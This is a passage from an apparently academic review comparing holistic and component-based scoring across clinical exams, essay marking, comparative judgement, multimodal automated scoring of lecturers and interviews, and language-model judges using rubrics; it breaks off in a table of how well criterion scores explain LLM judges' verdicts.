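Global ratings and checklist scores correlated .76, so they shared 58% of their variance. Correcting for disagreement between raters raises the correlation to .76/√(.78 × .81) = .96, which would put the shared variance at about 91%. But the same rater completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies, so the correction probably exaggerates how similar the forms are. The reliabilities used in the correction (.78 and .81) also come from a different set of studies than the correlation.

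Wood and Pugh count 7 studies in the review in which rating scales distinguished levels of training better than checklists, 2 in which checklists did better, and 25 in which neither did better.

The "global ratings" in these studies were usually sums of component ratings, so the studies do not quite compare overall ratings with component ratings. Ilgen and colleagues counted any form with more than two response options per item as a global rating scale, and these scales had six items on average. In the study of family doctors, the "global" score came from five five-point scales. The success of these ratings shows that judging how well someone did something can be more informative than recording whether they did it, but it does not show that an overall judgement contains more than its component ratings.

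*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports checklist scores, ratings on nine competencies and an overall performance rating for 144 trainees. The overall rating correlated .85 with the competency ratings but only .19 with the checklist. The checklist was unreliable, but this cannot easily explain such a low correlation. Even if the checklist's reliability were .3 and the overall rating's were .8, the corrected correlation would be only about .39. The examiners' overall ratings were therefore close to a sum of their competency ratings and only weakly related to the number of actions trainees completed.

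Most of the trainees also took a knowledge test, and their scores correlated .27 with the overall rating and .24 with the competency ratings. Based on these figures, the part of the overall rating that the competency ratings do not predict correlates only about .13 with test scores, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 142 people.

Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, compared detailed checklists with single overall ratings from examiners who had not first filled in a checklist. At eight stations, examiners scored 39 medical students with checklists and gave 57 others one global rating per station. The two methods were equally reliable, and their scores correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test.

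Checklist items can also be scored on a scale instead of ticked. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* describes an ultrasound skills test taken by 45 doctors, in which examiners scored each checklist item on a five-point scale. The checklist and a global rating both distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

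Even if examiners score every component well, the list of components might still omit what makes a piece of work good. Sadler argues that this is unavoidable for essays, designs, performances and other work with no single right answer. He claims that even if teachers never made mistakes, many works would get a different grade from adding up scores on preset criteria than from judging the whole directly.

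Part of the argument is that any usable list of criteria will leave out features that are important in some essays. Such lists usually have 6 to 12 entries, but Sadler once compiled more than 50 criteria from published lists and could have added more. A teacher may discover while reading that an unlisted criterion is crucial to the quality of a particular essay.

The listed criteria also overlap. They are harder to tell apart when a teacher applies them to actual work than when the teacher writes them down. After scoring the first few, the teacher may find that those scores already cover nearly everything the remaining criteria were supposed to measure.

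Sadler also observes that an essay can seem brilliant without being outstanding on every criterion, or do well on every criterion and still seem mediocre. When the total looks wrong, many teachers trust their overall judgement and adjust the component scores until the total agrees with it. This practice amounts to a deliberate halo effect, and it would make a regression of overall grades on component scores fit almost perfectly.

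These observations come from conversations with academics, so they do not show how often the discrepancies occur or whether a second teacher would see the same ones. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) states that the claimed validity of holistic marking remains largely unsubstantiated. Even if everything Sadler describes does happen, that would not show whether the quality of a work is irreducible or the list is just too short.

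Overlap between criteria is no evidence that quality can't be reduced to them. If clarity and organisation partly measure the same thing, adding their ratings counts the shared part twice, but no information is missing. Overlap does make it hard to say how much each criterion matters, which is a problem for feedback.

Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. All clearly outstanding work must excel on every criterion, and all work that is strong on every criterion must be good overall. The first requirement is too demanding. Even if the list is complete, an outstanding story may have a few spelling mistakes because spelling matters only a little. Teachers might also give extra weight to a work's best feature, which Birnbaum's range model allows.

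The second requirement is more useful. If an essay scores 6 on every criterion, every weighted average of its scores is also 6, whether the weights are fixed or configural. A teacher who reliably gives it a 4 must be responding to something the scores do not contain. Perhaps each section is well argued but they all make the same point, or the teacher has read everything in the essay many times before. A teacher could name both faults and add them to the list of criteria.

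Some teachers told Sadler about an "indefinable" quality that they could not name, but someone else might be able to name it.

However, after seeing any grade, we can add a criterion to the list that explains it, such as a lack of "authority". People therefore have to be able to score a new criterion without knowing the grade.

A longer list also takes longer to use. Marking 30 essays against 50 criteria requires 1,500 judgements. Many would be pointless, since comic timing may be crucial in one story and irrelevant in the next. Sadler therefore gives a good argument against fixing a short list and its weights before seeing the work. His argument does not rule out analysing each judgement afterwards, and he says that a teacher who has judged a work as a whole must refer to criteria to explain the grade.

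### Holistic and analytic marking of essays

Researchers disagree about whether holistic or analytic scoring makes essay markers more consistent. Bannò and colleagues, summarising research on second-language writing, report that holistic scoring is faster, less demanding and generally produces more agreement. Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, cite research that found no significant difference between the two methods and substantial agreement between the grades they produce. They add that the studies of German texts are few and hard to compare. According to *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics*, successive reviews have concluded that neither method is better for reliability, validity or learning.

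Part of the confusion may come from comparing the overall score with each component score separately. A fair comparison would set it against the sum of the component scores.

Teachers can agree on an essay's total score and still give the student conflicting feedback. Suppose one teacher gives an essay 5 for argument and 3 for style, and another gives it 3 for argument and 5 for style. Both award 8 points, so they agree on the grade, but the student would get opposite advice. Sadler observes that teachers often agree on the grade while disagreeing substantially about the criteria.

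An overall score alone gives a student no advice. It also hides differences in what markers value, since two markers can give the same essay a 6 for different reasons. Analytic scores show these differences. Guides to good practice recommend them for students because they are more detailed, but *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* found no studies confirming that students benefit from the detail.

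The same article describes a British university department that tried to combine the methods. Markers gave each exam essay an overall mark, as they always had, and also recorded how well it met each criterion. The researchers used random forests to predict the overall marks of 3,436 of these essays from the criterion ratings. Random forests are a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and can detect interactions and thresholds that a weighted sum would miss.

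The criteria that best predicted the marks were not the ones that experienced staff had expected to matter most. Staff who publish weights for their criteria may therefore be misinforming students about how they mark. But the new ranking is uncertain too, because several pairs of criteria correlated above .7, and a decision tree can use either criterion in such a pair to make much the same prediction. Markers also gave each essay both its overall mark and its criterion ratings, so their overall impression could have affected the ratings.

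### Judging by comparison

Comparative judgement goes further than holistic marking by dispensing with scores. Assessors see two works side by side and say only which is better. Each work takes part in many such comparisons, usually with different assessors, and a statistical model turns the decisions into a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, and most versions now use the Bradley–Terry model:

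probability that A beats B = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Here a and b are the positions of works A and B on the scale, and e is about 2.718. Assessors should prefer A 73% of the time if it is one unit above B, and 88% of the time if it is two units above. A computer finds the positions that make the assessors' actual decisions most probable.

Assessors do not have to turn an impression into a number, so it does not matter if one of them is severe or never awards top marks. This removes much of the trouble with response functions. But the distances on the scale depend on how consistently assessors choose, so two essays will be far apart if nearly everyone prefers the same one, even if everyone thinks it only slightly better.

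The usual measure of reliability is the share of the variance in the estimated positions that is not due to estimation error. If the positions have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.8)/4 = .80. In 2019 San Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 comparative assessments and found that a reliability of .70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per work, and .90 takes 26 to 37. Since each comparison involves two works, 100 essays would need 1,300 to 1,850 decisions to reach .90.

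Some published reliability coefficients are too high. To save time, software can use earlier decisions to pair essays that seem close in quality. In 2015 Tom Bramley showed with simulations that this inflates the coefficient. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other winners, so it has less chance to lose to weaker essays, which would reveal the mistake.

A reliable scale shows that the assessors share a standard, but not whether they are responding to insight, length or neat handwriting. The scale can also hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of assessors care mainly about argument and always prefer essay A, while 40% care mainly about style and always prefer essay B. The model puts A only 0.4 units above B, just as it would if every assessor had found the two essays hard to separate.

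Comparative judgement is also consistent with assessors simply adding up components. An assessor could add up argument, evidence and style for each essay and choose the essay with the higher total, with some random error. The essays' positions on the scale would then be weighted sums of the components. An analyst could test this by asking other people to score the components and checking how well their scores predict the positions.

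### Confidence, fluency and the right to an explanation

If expert judgement is the standard, the choice of expert matters. *Rating learners' clinical performance* (2021) notes that differences between assessors often account for more of the variance in ratings than differences between trainees do. If one assessor's rating has a reliability of .3, averaging the ratings of eight independent assessors raises the reliability to .77.

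Averaging does not remove a bias that all eight examiners share, such as mistaking a confident manner for competence or fluent prose for good reasoning. An experimenter could test this by filming a surgeon doing the same procedure twice, with the same small errors, once briskly and once hesitantly. If the brisk version gets a higher overall rating, examiners are rewarding manner. They might defend this when the task is to reassure a patient, but it would be hard to defend when the task is to close a wound.

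Component ratings do not automatically solve the problem, since an examiner can also overrate a confident trainee's knot-tying. A checklist offers more protection, because it is harder to mistake an omitted step for a completed one. But Ilgen and colleagues point out that a global rating can reflect a dangerous departure from good practice. A trainee might complete every listed step and also do something dangerous that the checklist does not cover.

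An overall rating is also hard to justify to the person who receives it. A trainee who fails a station because the examiner "just wasn't convinced" cannot correct the fault and has little basis for an appeal. A checklist gives the trainee specific marks to dispute, although *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* observes that these marks often do not show whether the underlying problem was knowledge, skill or reasoning.

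Component scores are a worse justification than they seem if the examiner adjusted them to fit a grade already decided, because the student then gets a detailed account of reasons that were not the real ones. A teacher who relies on an overall judgement can be more honest by writing down what decided the grade, even if it was not in the published criteria. But students who prepared according to those criteria could fairly object to losing marks for something they were never told about. A teacher who wants to be free to consider other qualities should tell students before they start that the criteria are incomplete.

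## How automated systems combine video, sound and text into an overall score

The designer of an automated scoring system has to decide in advance how the overall score relates to the component ratings, because the system needs a defined target to predict. A human examiner can give an overall rating without making that decision.

Developers can train a system to predict component ratings and then add them up, or train it on overall ratings directly. They can also train it on both at once, so that what it learns about a component such as clarity helps it predict the overall rating.

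The designer must also choose when to merge the modalities, a step called fusion. In early fusion, the designer combines the measurements of face, voice and words into one list and trains a single model on it. In late fusion, the designer trains a separate model on each modality and then combines the models' predictions, for instance by averaging them.

These choices build in different assumptions about emergence:

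| Design | What it assumes about the overall rating |
|---|---|
| Sum of predicted components | The components cover everything, and each contributes a fixed amount |
| Direct prediction | It may depend on anything in the recording |
| Joint prediction | It depends on some of the same cues as the components |
| Late fusion by a weighted sum | Each modality contributes a fixed amount, whatever the others are |
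| Early fusion | Modalities may interact, if the model can represent interactions |

How a system combines video, sound and text is a separate choice from whether it calculates the overall score from component scores. A system can use early fusion to score clarity, taking account of how voice and words interact, and still compute the overall score as a plain sum of the component scores.

Early fusion permits interactions but does not guarantee them. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, point out that a linear model trained on a merged list of text and image features only adds a text score to an image score. A linear model of words and voice would likewise add the effect of warm words to the effect of a flat voice and miss the sarcasm.

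### A system for scoring lecturers

Suen and Hung, who suggest that overall ratings are partly "not reducible to individual components alone", chose direct prediction and early fusion. They obtained videos of 120 instructors from three Taiwanese online course platforms and recruited about 30 experts, three of whom rated each video. They removed the parts without speech and cut the rest into 10,360 overlapping two-second clips, about 86 per instructor. Each clip received the ratings of the whole video, so a clip in which a lively lecturer looked bored was still labelled as lively.

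The system describes each clip with 4,374 numbers: 3,780 for the face, 7 for the eyes, 203 for the voice and 384 for the meaning of the words. Suen and Hung trained seven models on these numbers, one for the overall rating and one for each component. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can split the clips by voice and then by face, so XGBoost can represent interactions between modalities.

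The predictions accounted for 59% of the variance in the experts' overall ratings (R² = .59). For the components, R² ranged from .48 for topic to .61 for voice. Models that used only one modality mostly had an R² between .12 and .32.

Suen and Hung also estimated how much each model relied on each modality, using a method called SHAP that divides every prediction among the features behind it. In the model for the overall rating, the face accounted for 35%, the voice 34%, the words 20% and the eyes 11%. The component models relied more heavily on a single modality, with words accounting for 82% in the model for topic and sound for 74% in the model for voice.

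These shares cannot show whether features interact, because SHAP splits the effect of an interaction among the features involved. Words and delivery each get a share of 50% for the imaginary judge who gave ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 5, but they would also get 50% each if the judge just added their effects and gave ratings of 0, 1, 1 and 2.

The study has 10,360 clips but only 120 independent cases, because all of a lecturer's clips carry the same rating. Suen and Hung sensibly tested the system on lecturers who were not in its training data, but that left only 18 people, or 15% of the 120, for the test. With 18 cases, an R² of .59 is compatible with a true value between about .2 and .8. We therefore cannot conclude that the overall rating is easier to predict than topic, or harder to predict than voice.

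### The missing comparison

Suen and Hung support their claim that overall ratings are partly irreducible by citing only the meta-analysis of judgements from brief clips, which did not examine how cues combine. Their own results do not test the claim either. Their combined model did far better than any single-modality model, but this would also be expected if the modalities' contributions simply added up. If four modalities were uncorrelated and each explained 15% of the variance alone, a weighted sum of them would explain 60%. Real modalities overlap, which lowers the total, but some of Suen and Hung's single-modality models explained about 30%.

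Retraining the same kind of model, with each tree limited to features from one modality, could test whether the modalities interact. If R² stayed near .59, the result would give no evidence that the system needs interactions between face, voice and words.

That comparison would still not show whether the overall rating contains more than the six components. Testing this would require comparing the direct model with a weighted sum of the six predicted component scores on the same new lecturers. In a sharper test, Suen and Hung could train a model to predict, from the recordings, the part of the experts' overall rating that their own component ratings don't explain. If the model succeeded with new lecturers, the experts must have responded to something in the videos that their component ratings missed, though it might be something unrelated to teaching, such as good lighting. With 18 test lecturers,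 the result would probably be inconclusive.

Even a larger study of this design would miss some of the most likely emergent qualities, such as the coherence of a lecture, which nobody can judge from two seconds of it. The system also summarises the speaker's voice over a longer stretch, but it has no comparable summary of the argument. Suen and Hung acknowledge that the system summarises signals instead of modelling how they develop over time.

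Later, they had 204 adult learners practise with the system for 30 days and scored a video from before and after. The overall score rose by 0.90 standard deviations of the individual changes, more than any of the six components, which rose by between 0.39 and 0.82, or 0.61 on average. This larger rise need not be emergence, because a plain average of the components could also produce it by cancelling some of the variation in individual learners' changes. If the changes in the components correlated at about .35 and varied equally, their average would also have risen by 0.90 standard deviations. There was no control group, and the system itself supplied the scores, so the study does not show how much improvement human experts would have noticed.

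### Scoring with the interactions removed

Hessel and Lee devised a test for interactions that needs only a finished model. To apply it to a system that scores words and delivery, the researcher has the system score every transcript with every delivery, including combinations that nobody recorded. The average score for a transcript across all deliveries shows what its words contribute, and the average for a delivery across all transcripts shows what the delivery contributes. For each actual presentation, the researcher then calculates:

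additive projection = average for its words + average for its delivery − average of all scores

If the system reproduces the imaginary judge's ratings exactly, the projections are 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5, which are also the predictions of the best additive model of the judge. Hessel and Lee prove that the projection is the closest additive approximation to a model's scores over all the combinations.

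The last step is to check how much accuracy remains, which depends on how people use the scores. If a university wants to know which presentations deserve more than a 3, the projected scores always lead to the same decisions as the judge's. If the pass mark is 2.25, three presentations pass on their projected scores, but only one passes on the judge's.

Hessel and Lee first tried the method on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures designed so that a system needs both the question and the picture. Removing the interactions cut a model's accuracy from 70% to 41%. They then tried it on seven tasks with text and images from social media, such as judging the sentiment of a post. In six of the seven, removing the interactions made almost no difference.

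On one of the sentiment tasks, the best model that could represent interactions classified 80.9% of the posts correctly, compared with 76.1% for a linear model. The better model's additive projection still got 80.7% right, so most of its advantage came from better use of the text and the image separately. The test is needed because a more flexible model's advantage is only weak evidence that modalities interact.

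In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026) compared early and late fusion, using XGBoost to classify emotions in recorded conversations. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, early fusion scored .602, late fusion .460 and a model that used only the words .594. They concluded that late fusion had lost useful connections between modalities, but the words-only model scored almost as high as early fusion without any such connections. Late fusion probably did badly because it gave the predictions from voice and face as much weight as those from the words. A weighted sum could have matched .594 by giving voice and face no weight. Early fusion's small advantage over words alone was not statistically significant, so these data give no clear sign of useful interactions between modalities.

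InterSHAP, an extension of SHAP, estimates the share of a model's output that comes from interactions. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) reports shares of only 3% to 5% in four models that predict survival in patients with a type of brain tumour. The least accurate model had the highest share. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the more accurate ones evidently were not more accurate because they relied more on interactions.

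A low share may reflect how researchers trained a model more than the task itself. *MSCR* (2026) describes a training method that raised the share in all three settings where the researchers tried it, without changing the models' architecture. The paper's version of InterSHAP averages each contribution over all the samples before discarding its sign, so interactions that raise some predictions and lower others can partly cancel out.

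Ordinary training can also produce a system that learns little from some of its inputs. In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a system trained on videos of people giving opinions quickly learned to use the words and then made little progress with sound and picture. Even if such a system shows no interactions between words, sound and picture, human judges of the same videos might still use them.

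The additive projection has the same limit, as Hessel and Lee recognise, because it tests a particular model on particular data. Applying it to recordings of people would also require combining one speaker's voice with another's face. The system was not trained on such recordings, so its scores for them could be arbitrary.

### When two modalities tell more than either

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, measure information instead of accuracy. They divide the information that two modalities give about a label into three parts. Redundant information is available from either modality, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

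Synergy in this sense resembles emergence, but additive judgements can have it too. If the judge's four presentations are equally common, knowing both words and delivery determines the rating and provides 1.5 bits of information. Knowing only that the words are good narrows the rating to a 2 or a 5, which provides half a bit. Delivery alone also provides half a bit, so the two cues together provide half a bit more than the sum of what each provides alone.

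To find the synergy, Liang and colleagues consider other ways of pairing words with delivery that keep the relation of each to the ratings unchanged, and choose the pairing in which the two together are least informative about the ratings. Here, that pairing always puts good words with good delivery and poor words with poor delivery, so anyone who knows the words learns nothing more from the delivery. Together, the two then provide half a bit of information. The synergy is the difference between 1.5 bits and half a bit, which is 1 bit.

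A judge who only adds, giving ratings of 0, 1, 1 and 2, also produces 1 bit of synergy. The calculation depends on which presentations get the same rating, not on how far apart the ratings are. Similarly, *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) finds that two sources together can provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone, even when every relationship is linear. Synergy therefore shows that an observer needs both modalities, but not that the effect of one depends on the other.

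With that caution, the estimates for real videos are plausible. In clips labelled for sarcasm, Liang and colleagues attribute 0.30 of 0.46 bits to synergy, about 65%. In opinion videos labelled for sentiment, they attribute 0.04 of 0.82 bits to it, about 5%, and most of the information comes from the words alone. The larger share for sarcasm fits the idea that sarcasm often lies in a mismatch between words and voice. However, when Liang and colleagues asked people to rate the synergy in the sarcasm clips, the raters agreed no better than chance.

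They also tested how well different kinds of fusion learn synergy, using artificial data whose labels depended only on synergy. A method that multiplies the features of one modality by those of another got 74% right, an additive method got 66%, and simple early fusion got 56%. Suen and Hung's XGBoost models, which also merge the modalities early, might do better, but merging early does not show that they learned how face, voice and words interact.

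Large models that take in both video and sound may also make little use of the combination. In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three such models from 2025 on questions about music videos. Even for questions written to require both sight and sound, synergy made up only 10% to 13% of the information behind the models' answers. Removing the sound lowered accuracy on these questions by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Newer models may combine the two better.

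Fang and colleagues also found that synergy depends on the question. It fell when they kept the same video but asked which instrument was playing instead of whether the violin was playing the high pitch. A system might likewise combine face and voice differently when scoring sincerity than when scoring clarity.

### Interviews and speaking tests

Researchers have built many systems that score recorded job interviews, but few of their studies compare a direct overall score with one built from components. *Listening to the Unspoken* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition-winning system that merges video, sound and text from six answers to predict five ratings. The competition ranked systems by their average error across the ratings, so we cannot tell from the ranking whether any one rating contains more than the others.

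In *Session-Level Spoken Language Assessment with a Multimodal Foundation Model via Multi-Target Learning*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) scored a four-part English speaking test on a scale from 2 to 5.5. Their earlier system used a separate model for each part and averaged the results, with a typical error of .375. The new system processes the whole session and learns the part scores and the overall score together, which reduced the error to .362.

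An emergent quality cannot explain this apparent advantage of judging the whole, because the overall score in these data is defined as the average of the four part scores. The new system's error of .362 also comes from averaging its predictions for the four parts. Access to a learner's other answers probably helps the system score each part, because the same person's fluency and grammar show up in all of them. The advantage is also small, since a rival system with separate models for each part had an error of .364.

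For job interviews, the most informative data are the human ratings in *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 646 people applying for a fictitious management traineeship. After watching a candidate's six answers, professional recruiters rated four competencies: integrity, collegiality, social versatility and development orientation (willingness to learn and grow). They also gave an overall rating of how well the candidate would meet the position's requirements. A weighted sum of the four competency ratings explained 87% of the variance in this overall rating.

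That is more than independent errors would allow. Zhang and colleagues estimate the reliability of the overall rating at .38 if differences in severity between recruiters count as error, and at .58 if they do not. Even if .58 is the reliability of a single recruiter, the reliability of two recruiters' average would be only about .73, below .87. The same people gave all the ratings, as in Suen and Hung's study, so the errors are probably related.

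A designer could therefore reproduce these overall ratings almost perfectly from the recruiters' competency ratings, but partly because both contain the same errors, such as those caused by a recruiter's mood. A system that uses only the recordings has no information about that mood, so its component scores might explain much less of the overall rating. This shortfall would not be evidence of an emergent quality.

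Zhang and colleagues also compared systems that predict the candidates' personality ratings. The systems that used several modalities did best, but only modestly better than those that used the words alone. This leaves limited room for interactions between the words and the face and voice to improve predictions of personality, though delivery might matter more for the overall rating.

### Feedback that does not explain the score

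Suen and Hung built their system to help people improve, so it shows learners the overall score alongside the six component scores. But a separate model produces the overall score, without using the component scores as input. A learner could therefore improve on all six components and still get a lower overall score, and could not tell why from the component scores.

The system also shows charts of the emotions in the learner's face, voice and words, as clues to why the scores are high or low. Separate software produces these charts, and the scoring models do not use them. A chatbot uses the charts, the scores and summaries of the recording to answer questions such as why a score is low. Experts gave 30 of its conversations an average of 4.1 out of 5 for meeting coaching standards. Good coaching can help learners even if it does not identify what lowered their scores, but they may assume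 that it has.

The component scores could simply restate an overall score, a risk that Bannò and colleagues raise for essay-scoring systems. The SHAP shares are some evidence against this in Suen and Hung's system, because a system that merely repeated one overall judgement would probably not rely on words to score topic and sound to score voice. Bannò and colleagues' test would provide stronger evidence by checking whether the system can identify a particular speaker's weakest components.

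In *E-AVI*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) try to connect the explanation to the score. Their system first writes timestamped observations from an interview, then uses them to predict ratings. Human checkers found that the recordings fully supported 81% of the observations and did not support 7% at all.

These written observations explain only part of the score, because the system also receives a numerical summary of the video, sound and text that nobody can read. On a public set of interviews, the system's predictions had a rank correlation of .54 with the human ratings. This fell to .44 without the written observations and to .26 without the numerical summary, so the score evidently depends heavily on information that the explanation cannot show. If a candidate asks a question that the observations don't answer, the system searches the recording again but leaves the score unchanged. Its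 answer may therefore cite something that was not among the written observations used to produce the score.

*PolyInterview* (2026) describes a practice interviewer that avoids this problem by calculating the overall score from its parts. The system scores behaviours such as eye contact, combines them into broader aspects and then into two tracks, and averages the two tracks. A candidate can trace the score back to specific behaviours. However, the last step cannot add credit for a particular combination of track scores, since each track always counts for half.

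A designer could show the sum of the component scores and the direct prediction of the overall score separately. A learner might see a sum of 3.8 and a direct prediction of 4.2. The system could not explain the extra 0.4, but the learner would know how much of the score is unexplained. The designer could also check whether these differences tend to favour particular groups of people.

### Interactions learned from biased raters

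A system that learns interactions from human ratings will also learn the unfair ones. Suppose that experts raise a male lecturer's rating by one point when he sounds assertive, but lower a woman's by one point when she sounds equally assertive. This is an interaction because the effect of the voice depends on who is speaking. A model with early fusion can learn it because its input combines facial and vocal features in one list.

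In Suen and Hung's data, 72% of the lecturers were men. Suppose the experts added one point for assertiveness in men and deducted one in women, and the same share of each group was assertive. An additive system would then give every assertive lecturer the average effect, 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 points. It would underestimate the experts' bonus for men and reward women for something the experts penalised. A system that learned the interaction between gender and assertiveness would match the experts' ratings better but be less fair, and a designer who compared the two systems only by accuracy would choose it.

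Even with interactions removed, a system can be unfair, because it can still learn a fixed penalty for women. Building the overall score from components would not help either if the experts had the same prejudice when they rated voice. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the recruiters' overall ratings and most of their competency ratings varied with candidates' gender and education. These differences were small, and the ratings alone cannot show whether some of them reflect real differences in suitability for the job.

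Researchers could test for prejudice directly by filming men and women delivering the same script, each in both an assertive and a hesitant manner. If assertiveness raises the system's scores for men and lowers them for women, the system has learned an unfair interaction between gender and manner. The experts should also rate these recordings. If their ratings show the same pattern, retraining the system on more of them would only make it reproduce the prejudice more accurately.

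## Language models as judges: one overall score or weighted criteria

Suen and Hung had to train their system on expert ratings before it could score anyone. A large language model can grade an essay or a chatbot's answer from written instructions alone, and researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Whoever writes the instructions decides whether the judge scores the text as a whole or criterion by criterion.

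### From a rubric to a number

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to ask it for one overall score, say from 1 to 10, and let it work out what matters. Many designers add a rubric, a list of criteria, and then have to choose how to get a single score from it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call the options explicit and implicit aggregation.

With explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a fixed formula combines the results:

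score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the weights, and gives one score. The judge can give an otherwise good answer a low score because of a single failure, but no formula shows how it arrived at that score.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. It has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall to avoid. For explicit aggregation, they set the weights by hand at 1 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall, for a total of 5.2. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one of recommending a safe dose scores 4.2/5.2 = .81. An answer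 that recommends the right dose and explains it, but leaves out the arithmetic, the patient's data and a comment on one test result, scores 3.5/5.2 = .67. A doctor would surely prefer the second answer, and a judge that gave one overall score after reading the rubric could score it higher too.

Criterion scores can also influence one another. Seßler and colleagues asked older models, such as GPT-4 and o1, for nine criterion scores and an overall score in one reply, so each score could depend on those already written. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested whether requesting each criterion score separately reduces this halo effect. After allowing for an essay's general quality, the median correlation between criteria fell from .31 to .16 across six cheaper models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests by default for the same reason. Separate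 requests don't guarantee distinct scores, since Bannò and colleagues found that a model's overall score can match people's component scores better than its own component scores do.

### Fitting the weights to human scores

If people have already given overall scores to some of the texts, an analyst can fit the weights to those scores instead of choosing them. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) do this with AnalyticScore, which grades answers of one to five sentences to school exam questions.

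GPT-4.1 first reads students' answers to a question and extracts 15 statements that an answer might contain. For each answer, a smaller model then labels every statement 2 if the answer directly paraphrases it, 1 if the answer partially paraphrases it and 0 otherwise. Finally, a regression on human scores gives each label of each statement its own weight, and sets thresholds that turn the sum of an answer's weights into a score.

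Suppose a direct paraphrase of statement A is worth 1.5, a partial paraphrase of statement B is worth 0.4 and a direct one 1.2. If the thresholds are 1 and 2.5, an answer with all of A and part of B totals 1.9 and scores 1. A teacher who thinks the answer fully states B can change B's label from partial to direct, which raises the total to 2.7 and the score to 2. The thresholds act as a response function, so the regression doesn't require equal steps on the human scale.

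Kim and colleagues tested the system on ten questions with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. These are some of the averages:

| Scorer | All questions | Science | Informational reading | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scorers | .88 | .93 | .79 | .91 |
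| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on scored answers and given the rubric | .78 | .82 | .76 | .68 |
| AnalyticScore, with GPT-4.1-mini as labeller | .72 | .78 | .68 | .60 |
| GPT-4.1, given the rubric and scored examples | .63 | .67 | .68 | .45 |
| NAM, an earlier and partly interpretable system | .56 | .64 | .52 | .40 |

AnalyticScore did better than GPT-4.1 did when asked for an overall score. This doesn't establish that adding up components works better, because AnalyticScore's weights came from the full set of scored training answers, while GPT-4.1 was given only ten examples of each score. The Llama model trained on the same human scores did better than AnalyticScore by .06. It could use anything in an answer, including interactions between statements.

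The .06 gap could come from mislabelled statements, from a list that leaves something out, or from adding up the labels. On the literature questions, GPT-4.1-mini's labels agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels (about .53), while a specially trained Llama model's agreed much better (about .81). Yet AnalyticScore's accuracy was .60 with either labeller. Better labels evidently didn't help there, although the annotators labelled only 50 examples in each subject. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may miss the logic of complex questions. Using the same labels in a model that allows interactions would show whether the problem is the adding or the list.

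A designer can also keep the single score and specify how the judge should reach it. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B score 500 narrative responses from each of three school grades on a holistic rubric from 0 to 4. Their fullest prompt defines what the score should measure and describes the writing task. The judge then has to find evidence in the response, match it to a score in the rubric, and check whether something irrelevant, such as length or copying, could explain the evidence. The prompt also includes an example response for each score, with a written analysis.

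Agreement with the human scores was .81 to .89 across the three grades. It was .69 to .71 for a prompt with ordinary examples and .94 to .96 between two human raters. Asking the model only to reason step by step produced the lowest agreement, .50 to .55. With that prompt, the model gave a 2 to about 59% of the responses, while people gave a 2 to 20%.

Much of the improvement depended on the analysed examples. Without examples, the structured prompt raised agreement by only .05 to .09. None of the prompts asked for separate scores for qualities such as dialogue and pacing, so the experiment shows how to improve a holistic score but not whether a weighted sum would have been better.

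### Does the verdict follow from the criteria?

When a judge gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict, an analyst can run the same regression as for human experts. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions on which judges compare each model's answers with a baseline model's. The judges first said which answer was better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They then considered how much each criterion should count and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

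The table shows how much of the variance in the verdicts the criterion scores explained. All four judges are now old:

| Judge | Weighted sum | With squares and products added | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 55% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 48% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 39–40% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 29% | 71% |
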